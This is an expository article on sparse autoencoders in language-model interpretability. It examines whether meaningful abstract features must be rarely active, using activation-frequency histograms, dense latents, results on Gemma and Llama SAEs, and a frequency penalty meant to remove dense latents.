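# Whether interpretable abstract features must be rare or can be common

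## Sparse autoencoders and the expectation that meaningful features are rare

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before predicting the next token. Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers represent. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a very large set. People can often name these components. Examples in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) include the Byzantine Empire, two-digit numbers between 10 and 20, and criticism of Congress for inaction.

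Because an SAE explains each token with few components, most components are inactive on nearly all text. Researchers expected this because they thought models also use few components at a time, and they were suspicious of components that were often active. This expectation matters most for abstract concepts, which depend on context and may apply to long stretches of text. If such concepts are common inside a model, a tool that favours rare components may miss them or split them up.

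### Layers, features and latents

The models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, the vector has 1,024 entries. Its value for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

The individual entries of an activation vector have no special meaning, because one could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. The neurons inside a layer look like more natural units, but they are also hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page).

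Most researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction. An activation is then a weighted sum, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a feature's direction and aᵢ is that feature's strength on the token.

A unit of an SAE is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which obscures the fact that a latent may not match anything in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) formally states the hope that, for every unknown direction the model uses, the SAE will learn a direction close to it. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a list of the directions that a real language model uses.

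### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first computes one number for each latent from the activation x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

This is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E belongs to one latent and measures how far x points in a certain direction, b shifts the results up or down, and the activation function σ turns low results into zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's number, then adds the results together with a constant vector c. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is usually far larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream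 of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over millions or billions of activations to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The sparsity term S(z) grows with the activity of the latents, and the constant λ sets its weight in the loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same design for the encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

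There are three common ways to enforce sparsity:

- **L1** adds up the values of all the latents and penalises the sum, which is easy to train but also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active.
- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so that the loss needs no sparsity term.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold and sets every value below it to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combine it with a penalty on the plain number of active latents.

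The method needs some such constraint because, with more latents than dimensions, endless combinations of latents add up to the same activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that the problem is solvable only because they look for a combination with few active latents. The sparsity prior is the assumption that such a combination exists and is the right one. This assumption is part of the method before the SAE is trained on any data.

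After training, a researcher collects the passages on which a latent is most active and looks for what they share. With thousands or millions of latents, this has to be automated. Cunningham and colleagues have a language model read passages that activate the latent and write a description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

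Among the first five latents of one of their SAEs, a latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for the number 5 scored 0.57. A latent for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Five latents from an early layer aren't enough to draw a conclusion, but their scores suggest that a pattern visible in the token itself is easier to describe and predict. A known weakness of the score is that it can be high for a description that is far too broad. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scores highly.

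### Activation frequency and the sparsity budget

The activation frequency of a latent, also called its density, is the share of tokens on which its value is above zero. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The two are tied together by simple counting. Take N tokens and an SAE of width m, and mark every case in which a latent is active on a token. Counting token by token gives N × L0 marks. Counting latent by latent gives N times the sum of all the activation frequencies. The sum of the frequencies is therefore L0, and their mean is

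mean activation frequency = L0 / m

In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on 50/16,384 of tokens, or about 0.3%. A latent that is active on 20% of tokens contributes as much to L0 as about 66 average ones. If 250 latents were that frequent, they would account for the entire L0, and the other 16,134 could never be active.

The researcher sets the average frequency by choosing the width and the L0, so a low average is not a discovery about language models. Doubling the width at the same L0 halves it. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each one, but it would reveal no structure. Training does determine whether the latents are active about equally often or a few are active very often and many rarely.

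When the sparsity term counts active latents, as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' version, it does not single out frequent ones. Each latent adds λ to the loss on every token where it is active, so activating it lowers the total loss if it removes more than λ of reconstruction error. That condition is the same for a latent active once in a million tokens and for one active on every fifth token. The sparsity term discourages frequent latents indirectly. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" both apply to a token. Using two latents adds 2λ to the loss, while using a single "dog" latent whose direction already contains the animal part adds λ. Training can then favour the narrower latent and leave the general one inactive, a failure known as absorption.

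A latent is commonly called dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) explains that training should ideally yield latents that are both sparse and meaningful, so dense latents raise the worry that they are artefacts of the training procedure. Bricken and colleagues had already used the distribution of latent frequencies as one of their main guides to whether an SAE was working, because they had no single metric for this.

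### Why researchers expected rarity

The idea is older than language models and comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field conjectured in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and wrote each patch as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns. The function they minimized had the same two parts as an SAE's loss, an error term and a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. They noted that one can interpret the penalty as a prior probability, an assumption made in advance about which codes are likely.

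The learned patterns were short edges at particular positions, angles and scales, and they resembled the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex (V1) respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without requiring sparsity, does not produce such edges from similar patches. A sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case where the code has more elements than the image has dimensions, as in a wide SAE.

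This was strong evidence that a sparse code can recover the building blocks of images, but weaker evidence that brains or other networks represent everything sparsely. Neuroscientists still disagree about how sparse the visual cortex is. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* found that in awake macaques, only about 0.5% of neurons responded to a given natural image at half their maximum or more. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes coding in the same area as distributed rather than strongly sparse, and cites work in which complex cells respond to a large fraction of natural images. Complex cells respond to an edge even when its exact position shifts, so they are a little more general than simple cells.

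Neuroscientists also distinguish population sparsity, where few units are active at any moment, from lifetime sparsity, where each unit is seldom active. An SAE's constraint is on population sparsity. If the same 50 latents were active on every token and all the others never were, the SAE would have an L0 of 50 without using any rare latents. Training does not end there because the SAE could reach only 50 dimensions and would reconstruct activations badly. But the constraint does allow a handful of permanently active latents among thousands of rare ones.

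The argument specific to neural networks starts from the premise that a model can use far more features than its activations have dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store extra features along directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also looks faintly active.

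Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when the price is worth paying. They made artificial data in which each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes these features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them, setting any negative result to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depends on S:

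| Each feature is active on | What the network stores | Inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | the two most important features, one dimension each | 100% |
| 20% of inputs | four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions | 26% |
| 10% of inputs | all five, arranged as a pentagon | 8% |

The last column, which follows from the binomial distribution, explains the other two. A network can filter out interference from a single active feature, because the false signals are small or negative and the cut-off at zero removes them. When several features are active at once, their false signals add up, and different combinations become hard to tell apart. For example, two features may lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. The network can represent either one when it is active alone, but not both when they are active together. If the two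 are independent, both are active on one input in 400 when each is active on 5% of inputs, and on one in four when each is active on half.

The result supports the claim that if features are rare, a network can pack many of them into few dimensions, and that a network that benefits from doing so will probably hold a great many rare features. It doesn't show that every meaningful feature is rare. Elhage and colleagues chose to make the toy data sparse, reasoning that many things in the world occur rarely. For example, they note that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music, and that people with a modest public presence must come up in fewer than one token in a million. These are particular people and topics, which are almost certainly rare. The examples don't show how often a token belongs to a promise, a summary or a sarcastic remark.

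The toy networks also represent frequent features, but give them more space. In the fully dense case, the two most important features each get a dimension to themselves. In a separate experiment, Elhage and colleagues began with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and made one of them more frequent. The other four directions moved away from it, leaving it more room. Because frequent features take up so much space, a network cannot represent many more of them than it has dimensions, but that limit is still generous. If 50 features were active on every token and each took a whole dimension of a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, 974 dimensions would remain for packing in rare ones. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of the toy results carries over to real networks.

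Some features are plausibly frequent. Sun and colleagues give the example of a token's distance from the start of its sentence. This distance is always relevant to whether a full stop comes next, so tracking it on every token would be useful to a model.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) was an early attempt to test the assumption on real models. It separates two hypotheses that are usually held together: that activations are sums of feature directions, and that only a few features contribute to any one activation. Its measure roughly estimates how many features are active at once. In four small versions of BERT, an older language model, the activations looked sparse at every layer. They were sparsest at the input, became less sparse with depth, and grew sparser again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers detect a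 larger number of higher-level features. Abstract features may therefore be more common than token-level ones, which can be predicted from the current token or a short phrase. But the count per token would also rise if there were a greater variety of rare features and several happened to be active on the same token, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What "rare" and "abstract" can mean

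Activation frequency is the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active, so it doesn't show how the feature is spread across documents. In a set of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a feature that is active on every token of one document and nowhere else has an activation frequency of 0.1%. So does a feature that is active on exactly one token in every document.

Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script is a real example of a feature that is rare overall but concentrated in certain texts. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data, but within an Arabic passage the latent can be active on every token. On a corpus of Arabic newspapers, the same latent would be dense. A latent's frequency therefore depends on the text used to measure it. It also depends on what counts as active. When this latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script,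 compared with 98% when it is strongly active, so counting every faint activation overstates how often the latent responds to Arabic script.

"Abstract" is used just as loosely. Sometimes it means general, as "animal" is more general than "dog". A feature for animals must be active at least as often as a feature for dogs, because anything about dogs is also about animals. (A latent for animals may be active less often, because of absorption.) In other cases "abstract" means that a feature tracks a meaning or function across different wordings, so that one has to read the context to know whether it applies. Features that are abstract in this sense can be rare or common. Cunningham and colleagues found several latents for apostrophes, one associated with a following "s" and others with forms like "they'll" and "don't". Each is rarer than the apostrophe itself because it is active only in certain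 contexts. They also found a latent that is active on the words inside a pair of brackets and helps to predict the closing one. Almost any word can appear inside brackets, so only the context determines when this latent is active, and its frequency depends on how much bracketed text there is.

How abstract a concept is doesn't determine how often it appears in text. Deception is both general and dependent on context, but most text contains none, so a perfect latent for it would seldom be active. Commas are concrete and common, and Cunningham and colleagues report latents that respond only to full stops, to the word "the" or to line breaks. The fact that most latents are rarely active is therefore weak evidence about whether abstract features are rare. It is more useful to compare how often a latent is active with how often its concept is present. A deception latent active on one token in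 10,000 is not a problem if about that share of the text is deceptive. But if the only latent for "this passage is a story" were active on one token in 10,000 of a corpus full of novels, the SAE would have missed most occurrences of the concept.

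## What frequency distributions look like across models

An SAE's width and L0 determine the average activation frequency of its latents, but not how individual latents vary around that average. Researchers usually plot this variation as a histogram. In the SAEs described below, the great majority of latents are active on less than 1% of tokens, and a very small group is active on more than 10%. The size of that group depends heavily on how the SAE was built and which text it was run on.

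### How to read a frequency histogram

The horizontal axis shows activation frequency on a logarithmic scale, with each step to the left meaning ten times rarer. The height of a bar shows how many latents have a frequency in that range. Every latent counts once, however often it is active, so tall bars don't necessarily account for much of the SAE's activity. Multiplying the number of latents in a bar by their frequency gives the average number of those latents active per token.

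Take an invented SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 70, whose latents fall into four groups:

| Activation frequency | Number of latents | Share of latents | Active on an average token | Share of all activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 0.05% | 14 | 20% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 23% | 30 | 43% |
| 0.006% | 100,002 | 76% | 6 | 9% |

Almost all of this SAE's latents are rare. Only about one in 1,900 is dense, but the dense latents account for a fifth of all activations in the text. On a linear vertical axis, a bar of 70 latents would be invisible next to a bar of 100,000, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues put the number of latents on a logarithmic scale too.

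### The rarest latents in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained SAEs on 8 billion of the model's activations. Many of their histograms of latent frequency have two humps. In the example they discuss, one hump lies around a frequency of one in 10 million and the other around one in 100,000. They call the second hump the "high density cluster", although its latents activate about 10,000 times less often than the 10% threshold at which a latent now counts as dense.

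Bricken and colleagues found that almost all the latents they examined in the more frequent hump of the distribution were interpretable, while almost none in the rarer hump were. In the SAE they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. They left both groups out of their later analyses, so their results on interpretability cover the remaining 89%.

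Bricken and colleagues concluded that the hump of rare latents was an artefact of training, and found that with longer training more of these latents stopped activating completely. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication was published with their paper, was less sure. In Nanda's SAE, more than half of the latents had a frequency below one in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them were active together. The same direction appeared again when Nanda changed the random starting point, which suggested that it was a property of the model, but Nanda could not work out what it represented. Nanda then trained an SAE whose latents had to be perpendicular to this direction, and a new rare cluster formed around a different one. This suggests that training produces such a cluster anyway, even if the direction it forms around is a real property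 of the model.

Wider SAEs on the same model had more latents, including rarer ones. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that they had not yet found all the model's features. But some of the additional latents split up common things. One of the larger SAEs has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics. These latents add to the rare end of the histogram even though "the" is one of the most common words in English.

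### Width and L0 in Llama Scope

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 TopK SAEs with k = 50 on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The training text came from SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Half of the SAEs have 32,768 latents and half have 131,072. In the histograms for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, the distributions for the wider SAEs are shifted towards lower frequencies. The researchers expected this because both widths have the same k. The average frequency has to fall from 0.15% to 0.04%, whatever the model represents.

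He and colleagues also aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to have a frequency above 0.1, because they thought that too many frequent latents would probably be uninterpretable. An SAE with an L0 of 50 always meets this target, because its latents' frequencies add up to 50, so fewer than 500 of them can exceed 0.1. That is 1.5% of the latents in the narrower SAEs and 0.4% in the wider ones. Only a less sparse SAE could miss the target, such as the L1 versions with an L0 of around 150 that they trained for comparison.

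Their second target was that about 10% of latents should be inactive over a sample of 100,000 tokens. The share of inactive latents depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, like those in the interpretable hump of the one-layer model. If its activations fall at random, it has a 37% chance of never being active in the sample, which would look like a failure of training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used about 10 million tokens and called a latent dead only if it was active on fewer than one in 10 million, so the two figures for inactive latents are not comparable.

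### Activation functions in Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give more informative figures on dense latents. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. With an L0 of just under 100, up to 1,000 latents (0.8%) could be dense, but fewer than 0.06% (at most 78) were dense even in the least sparse SAEs.

They trained TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs on the same activations. Gated SAEs are an earlier design that uses an L1 penalty and determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more dense latents than Gated ones, though the share of dense latents dropped close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many dense latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer.

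With a threshold of 1% instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when the L0 was higher. The comparison changes because, in the histograms at an L0 of about 70, Gated SAEs lack the small separate hump that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have at the highest frequencies, but have a "shoulder" of latents active on 1% to 10% of tokens that the other two types lack.

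The L1 penalty is a plausible reason for the difference, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test this. It heavily penalizes a latent that is strongly active on a third of all tokens, while JumpReLU and TopK do not penalize activation strength.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues regarded the dense latents as a drawback. They expected that changing the loss could reduce them, but warned that this might worsen reconstruction. Gated SAEs reconstruct activations less well at the same L0. The researchers thought Gated SAEs might already be close to the best possible reconstruction without dense latents. If so, dense latents capture something in the activations that rarer latents describe less efficiently.

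Later releases have treated frequent latents in opposite ways. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) published JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their training included a frequency penalty that prevented high-frequency latents from forming. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, was designed to make the most frequent latents easier to study. It uses Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small first group of latents to reconstruct the activation without the larger groups, and its first groups are narrower than usual. Differences in latent frequency between the two releases could easily come from the training methods rather than the models.

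### Whether the frequent latents were interpretable

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs in June 2024. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Cunningham and Conerly found more high-frequency latents in TopK SAEs, and these latents tended to be less interpretable when the L0 was also high. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the same tendency for JumpReLU SAEs, and that interpretability improved in sparser SAEs. They do not give separate scores for frequent and rare latents, so the size of the difference is unknown.

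Their main interpretability results don't show whether dense latents are interpretable. Five people rated 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs, and found the three types of SAE similarly interpretable. If 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 405 contains 0.24 dense latents on average, so the raters probably didn't see any. A second test used Google's Gemini Flash model to describe 1,000 latents from each SAE and predict their activity. At the same rate, each sample would contain fewer than one dense latent on average, so an SAE's average score barely depends on whether its dense latents are meaningful.

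### How the text changes the distribution

Activation frequencies depend on both the text used to train the SAE and the text used to measure them. In an example of the second effect, He and colleagues trained an SAE on documents of up to 1,024 tokens, with exactly 50 latents active per token. After training, they replaced this rule with a fixed threshold that lets through 50 latents on average. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the L0 rose from 50 to 55, so the sum of all activation frequencies rose by a tenth with the same model and SAE.

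In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text. The text consisted of about 195,000 questions and answers from medical exams and research (roughly 50 million tokens). The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations at every L0 than Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs for the same models.

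The two sets of SAEs also had different kinds of latents. O'Neill and colleagues list medical latents for infectious mononucleosis, for the hair cells of the inner ear and for an enzyme that helps tell bacteria apart. Their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get". They argue that an SAE with a limited number of latents has to use them for the most common patterns in its training text, leaving few for specialised concepts.

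Like the latent for Arabic script, a medical latent is much rarer in general text than in medical text. Suppose one token in 20,000 of a medical corpus concerns mononucleosis, and medical text makes up 1% of a general corpus and is the only place the disease comes up. A perfect latent for the disease would then fire on one token in 20,000 in the medical corpus and one in 2 million in the general one. The second frequency is below the cutoff Bricken and colleagues used to exclude latents from their analysis.

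The medical study supports this only indirectly, because it has no frequency histograms. Its lists of latents are examples rather than random samples, and the medical list also includes general latents, such as one for negation. An SAE trained only on medical text would also be expected to reconstruct that text better than a general-purpose one. But the study does show that a general-purpose SAE can lack latents for concepts that the model represents, so a histogram of its latents' frequencies would leave those concepts out entirely.

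### A Zipf-like vocabulary

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, compared the whole frequency distribution of latents with that of words in a language. They studied dense retrievers, models that turn search queries and documents into vectors so a search engine can match them by meaning. ("Dense" here describes the vectors and is unrelated to dense latents.) They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on educational web pages, and treated each latent as a word in an artificial vocabulary.

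Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Clavié and colleagues counted how often each latent of a retriever called Nomic occurs in MS MARCO, a large collection of passages for testing search engines. They describe the result as Zipfian, but "not a perfect fit". The most frequent latents are saturated, and the rest of the curve is less steep than the one for words.

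The fit to Zipf's law could not have been perfect. Under Zipf's law, the frequencies of 32,768 items are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 10.97. Ordinary text has one word at each position, so the most common word would fill 1/10.97 of positions, or 9%. But 16 latents are active on each token, so the most common latent would have to be active on 16/10.97 of tokens, or 146%, which is impossible. The curve has to flatten at the top, and the excess activity has to go to latents further down. If the top latent is active on every token and the others keep Zipf's proportions, about 15 latents are dense, and they account for 28% of all activity. A Zipf-like distribution therefore includes a few very frequent latents, and removing them would make the distribution less like that of a language.

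Clavié and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies are useful for search. BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, gives more weight to terms that appear in few documents. On five test collections, BM25 applied to the latents averaged 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a simple dot product, which ignores how rare each latent is, averaged 0.381. In a separate test on MS MARCO, removing the most frequent 1% of latents lowered the score by only 1.0%, while removing the top 10% lowered it by 8.3%. The top 1% thus contribute little to search, but they could still have clear meanings, because a latent that is active in nearly every document cannot help to choose between documents, whatever it means.

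Clavié and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro sort the latents into three types, and they agreed with it on all 500 cases they checked. More than half of the latents respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology, across many different words. A third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", and about 10% respond to a narrow concept, such as buying. Latents that respond to a meaning across different wordings are therefore numerous, but Clavié and colleagues do not report how often each type activates, so the topic latents could be anywhere in the frequency distribution.

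### What a histogram can reveal about the model

A Zipf-like histogram could come from the text rather than from what the model has learned. A latent that is active exactly when a given word appears is as frequent as that word, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents still responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. They could not find convincing interpretations for the other latents. An SAE trained on a model with no knowledge of language could therefore have a skewed histogram and many latents that are easy to name.

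The rare end of a histogram can undercount a model's rare features, because an SAE may not have a latent for each one. O'Neill and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London when asked, so it must represent them somehow, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

The frequent end of the distribution is no easier to interpret. At the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and the same L0, a JumpReLU SAE has a hump of dense latents and a Gated SAE has a shoulder of moderately frequent ones. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so we can't tell from either histogram how many frequent features the model has. The JumpReLU SAE reconstructs them more accurately, which is some evidence that its frequencies are closer to the model's, but an SAE can be more accurate without using the model's own features.

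Histograms are more reliable for comparing SAEs if the width, L0 and text are the same. They can show that many latents are dead, or that a new penalty has removed the dense ones, but not what a latent responds to. A latent active on 15% of tokens would be in the same bar whether it tracks if the text is inside a quotation or has no recognisable meaning.

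## Whether frequent latents are less interpretable, and an attempt to remove them

Researchers came to distrust dense latents mainly because people and language models struggled to describe them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed SAE training to prevent dense latents from forming. They report the experiment in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, a progress update mostly about detecting harmful requests. The change removed nearly all dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. The team also found that interpretability scores fall as activation frequency rises. But training can split a dense latent into rarer pieces without making it more meaningful, and the usual scoring methods suit rare latents better than frequent ones.

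### Why the L0 penalty allows dense latents

Averaged over a batch of text, the L0 penalty of a standard JumpReLU SAE depends only on the mean activation frequency:

average penalty = λ(ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ω_M) = λ × M × mean frequency

where ωᵢ is the activation frequency of latent i and M is the width. The penalty is the same whether all latents are equally frequent or a few are active on half the text and the rest almost never. The same goes for TopK SAEs.

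Smith and colleagues attribute the rise of dense latents to this, but it only explains why nothing stops them from forming. A dense latent still has to reduce the reconstruction error on a large share of tokens, so something in the activations must make it useful.

### A penalty on the spread of frequencies

Their remedy is the quadratic-frequency penalty:

average penalty = λ × Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

The 1 inside the brackets gives the old L0 penalty. The other term grows with the square of the frequency, and ω₀ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. The penalty stays about the same for latents with frequencies far below ω₀ and is much larger for those far above it.

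Take an SAE with 1,000 latents and an L0 of 20. The frequencies must add up to 20, which can happen in many ways:

| Activation frequencies | L0 penalty | New penalty, ω₀ = 0.1 | New penalty, ω₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 latents at 2% | 20λ | 24λ | 60λ |
| 20 latents at 50%, the other 980 at about 1.02% | 20λ | 71λ | 530λ |

The formula also gives the penalty for activating a latent on one more token, which is λ(1 + 2ωᵢ/ω₀). With ω₀ = 0.1, this penalty is 1.02λ for a latent active on 0.1% of tokens and 11λ for one active on 50%. The frequent latent therefore has to remove almost eleven times as much reconstruction error as the rare one before activating it lowers the total loss.

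Smith and colleagues considered an even simpler penalty, λ times the sum of the squared frequencies, but it would barely penalize the rarest latents for activating. For a fixed mean frequency, minimizing it also minimizes the variance of the frequencies, so it would reduce the number of latents at both ends of the histogram, when they wanted to remove only the frequent ones.

### Weighting scores by frequency

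To find out whether the new SAEs were more interpretable, the team first had to decide how to average the scores. The usual method gives every latent the same weight. Smith and colleagues also weighted each latent by its frequency:

weighted score = Σ ωᵢsᵢ / Σ ωᵢ

Here sᵢ is the interpretability score of latent i. The unweighted average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the SAE. The weighted average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on a piece of text, which is closer to what a researcher sees when looking at a sentence.

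They illustrate the difference with an invented SAE. Most of its latents respond to a single pair of adjacent tokens each, and the remaining N latents reconstruct everything else in the N-dimensional activation. Suppose the SAE has 131,072 latents, N is 1,024, and each token activates one token-pair latent and all 1,024 of the others. If the token-pair latents score 1 and the others score 0, the unweighted average is 0.99 and the weighted average is 0.001. The SAE looks almost perfect by the unweighted average, although it has explained almost nothing.

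Real SAEs are much sparser than that, but the two averages can still differ a lot. In the example with 131,072 latents, the 70 dense ones accounted for a fifth of all activity. If they scored 0 and all the others scored 1, the unweighted average would be 0.9995 and the weighted average would be 0.80.

The individual scores are automated interpretability scores, but the model estimates only the latent's highest activation in each test passage. Some of the passages are ones where the latent is inactive. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the true values, so it measures how well the model ranks the passages by this activation.

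### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues used instruction data to train SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat-tuned version of the model. They tried ω₀ = 0.1 and ω₀ = 0.01, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

The new penalty removed the hump of dense latents and left the rest of the histogram much the same, particularly with ω₀ = 0.1. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Dense latents therefore improve reconstruction only a little in an SAE of this width.

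The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern. With frequency weighting, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU ones, although Gated SAEs were best at low L0. Nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 rose, but the new ones began to score higher again beyond a certain L0. The team had no good explanation for this and did not look into it.

Smith and colleagues also sorted latents by frequency in the standard JumpReLU SAEs and the new SAEs with ω₀ = 0.01. At every L0, the more frequent latents had lower scores on average, but the new SAEs still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable. Since the penalty had removed most latents active on more than 10% of tokens, "frequent" here probably means frequent compared with the rest of the same SAE. The frequent, interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence about latents active on a fifth or half of all tokens.

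### Whether the dense latents are gone or only divided

Smith and colleagues doubted that removing dense latents was the right aim. Some dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would remove good latents along with bad ones. The team also worried that the penalty might split one uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

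The penalty formula rewards splitting a frequent latent into several rarer ones. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of tokens, and training replaces it with four latents that have the same decoder direction but are each active on a different quarter of those tokens. The reconstruction can stay the same, and the L0 penalty stays at 0.4λ, but with ω₀ = 0.1 the new penalty falls from 2λ to 0.8λ. The encoder would have to tell the four groups of tokens apart, which limits how often this can happen, but the groups need not correspond to anything the model treats as different.

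The unchanged shape of the histogram does not rule this out. At a fixed L0, other latents have to make up for the activity of the lost dense latents. If dense latents had a fifth of all activity, the others would have to become 25% more active on average. Spread over more than 100,000 latents, that increase would hardly be visible on a logarithmic axis. Smith and colleagues point out that Gated SAEs may divide dense latents too. Some of the pieces could be in the "shoulder" of latents at 1% to 10% frequency that Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw in Gated SAEs.

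Dividing a frequent latent would also complicate the scores. If each piece is as hard to describe as the original, the weighted score stays the same, because four latents at 10% have the same total weight as one at 40%. If the pieces are easier to describe, the score rises. For example, a latent that tracks a token's distance from the start of its sentence might become several latents for first words, second words and so on. The score would improve, but the SAE would no longer show that the model tracks a single quantity.

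A reader of the post similarly objected that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace, a set of dimensions that the model uses on most tokens. Suppose a model stores two quantities in one plane and uses both on every token. Any two axes that span the plane capture both quantities exactly, so the SAE may learn axes that each mix the two. Each latent would then be frequent and look meaningless on its own. Splitting such latents into rarer ones could raise the scores while making the SAE's latents match the model's own features less closely.

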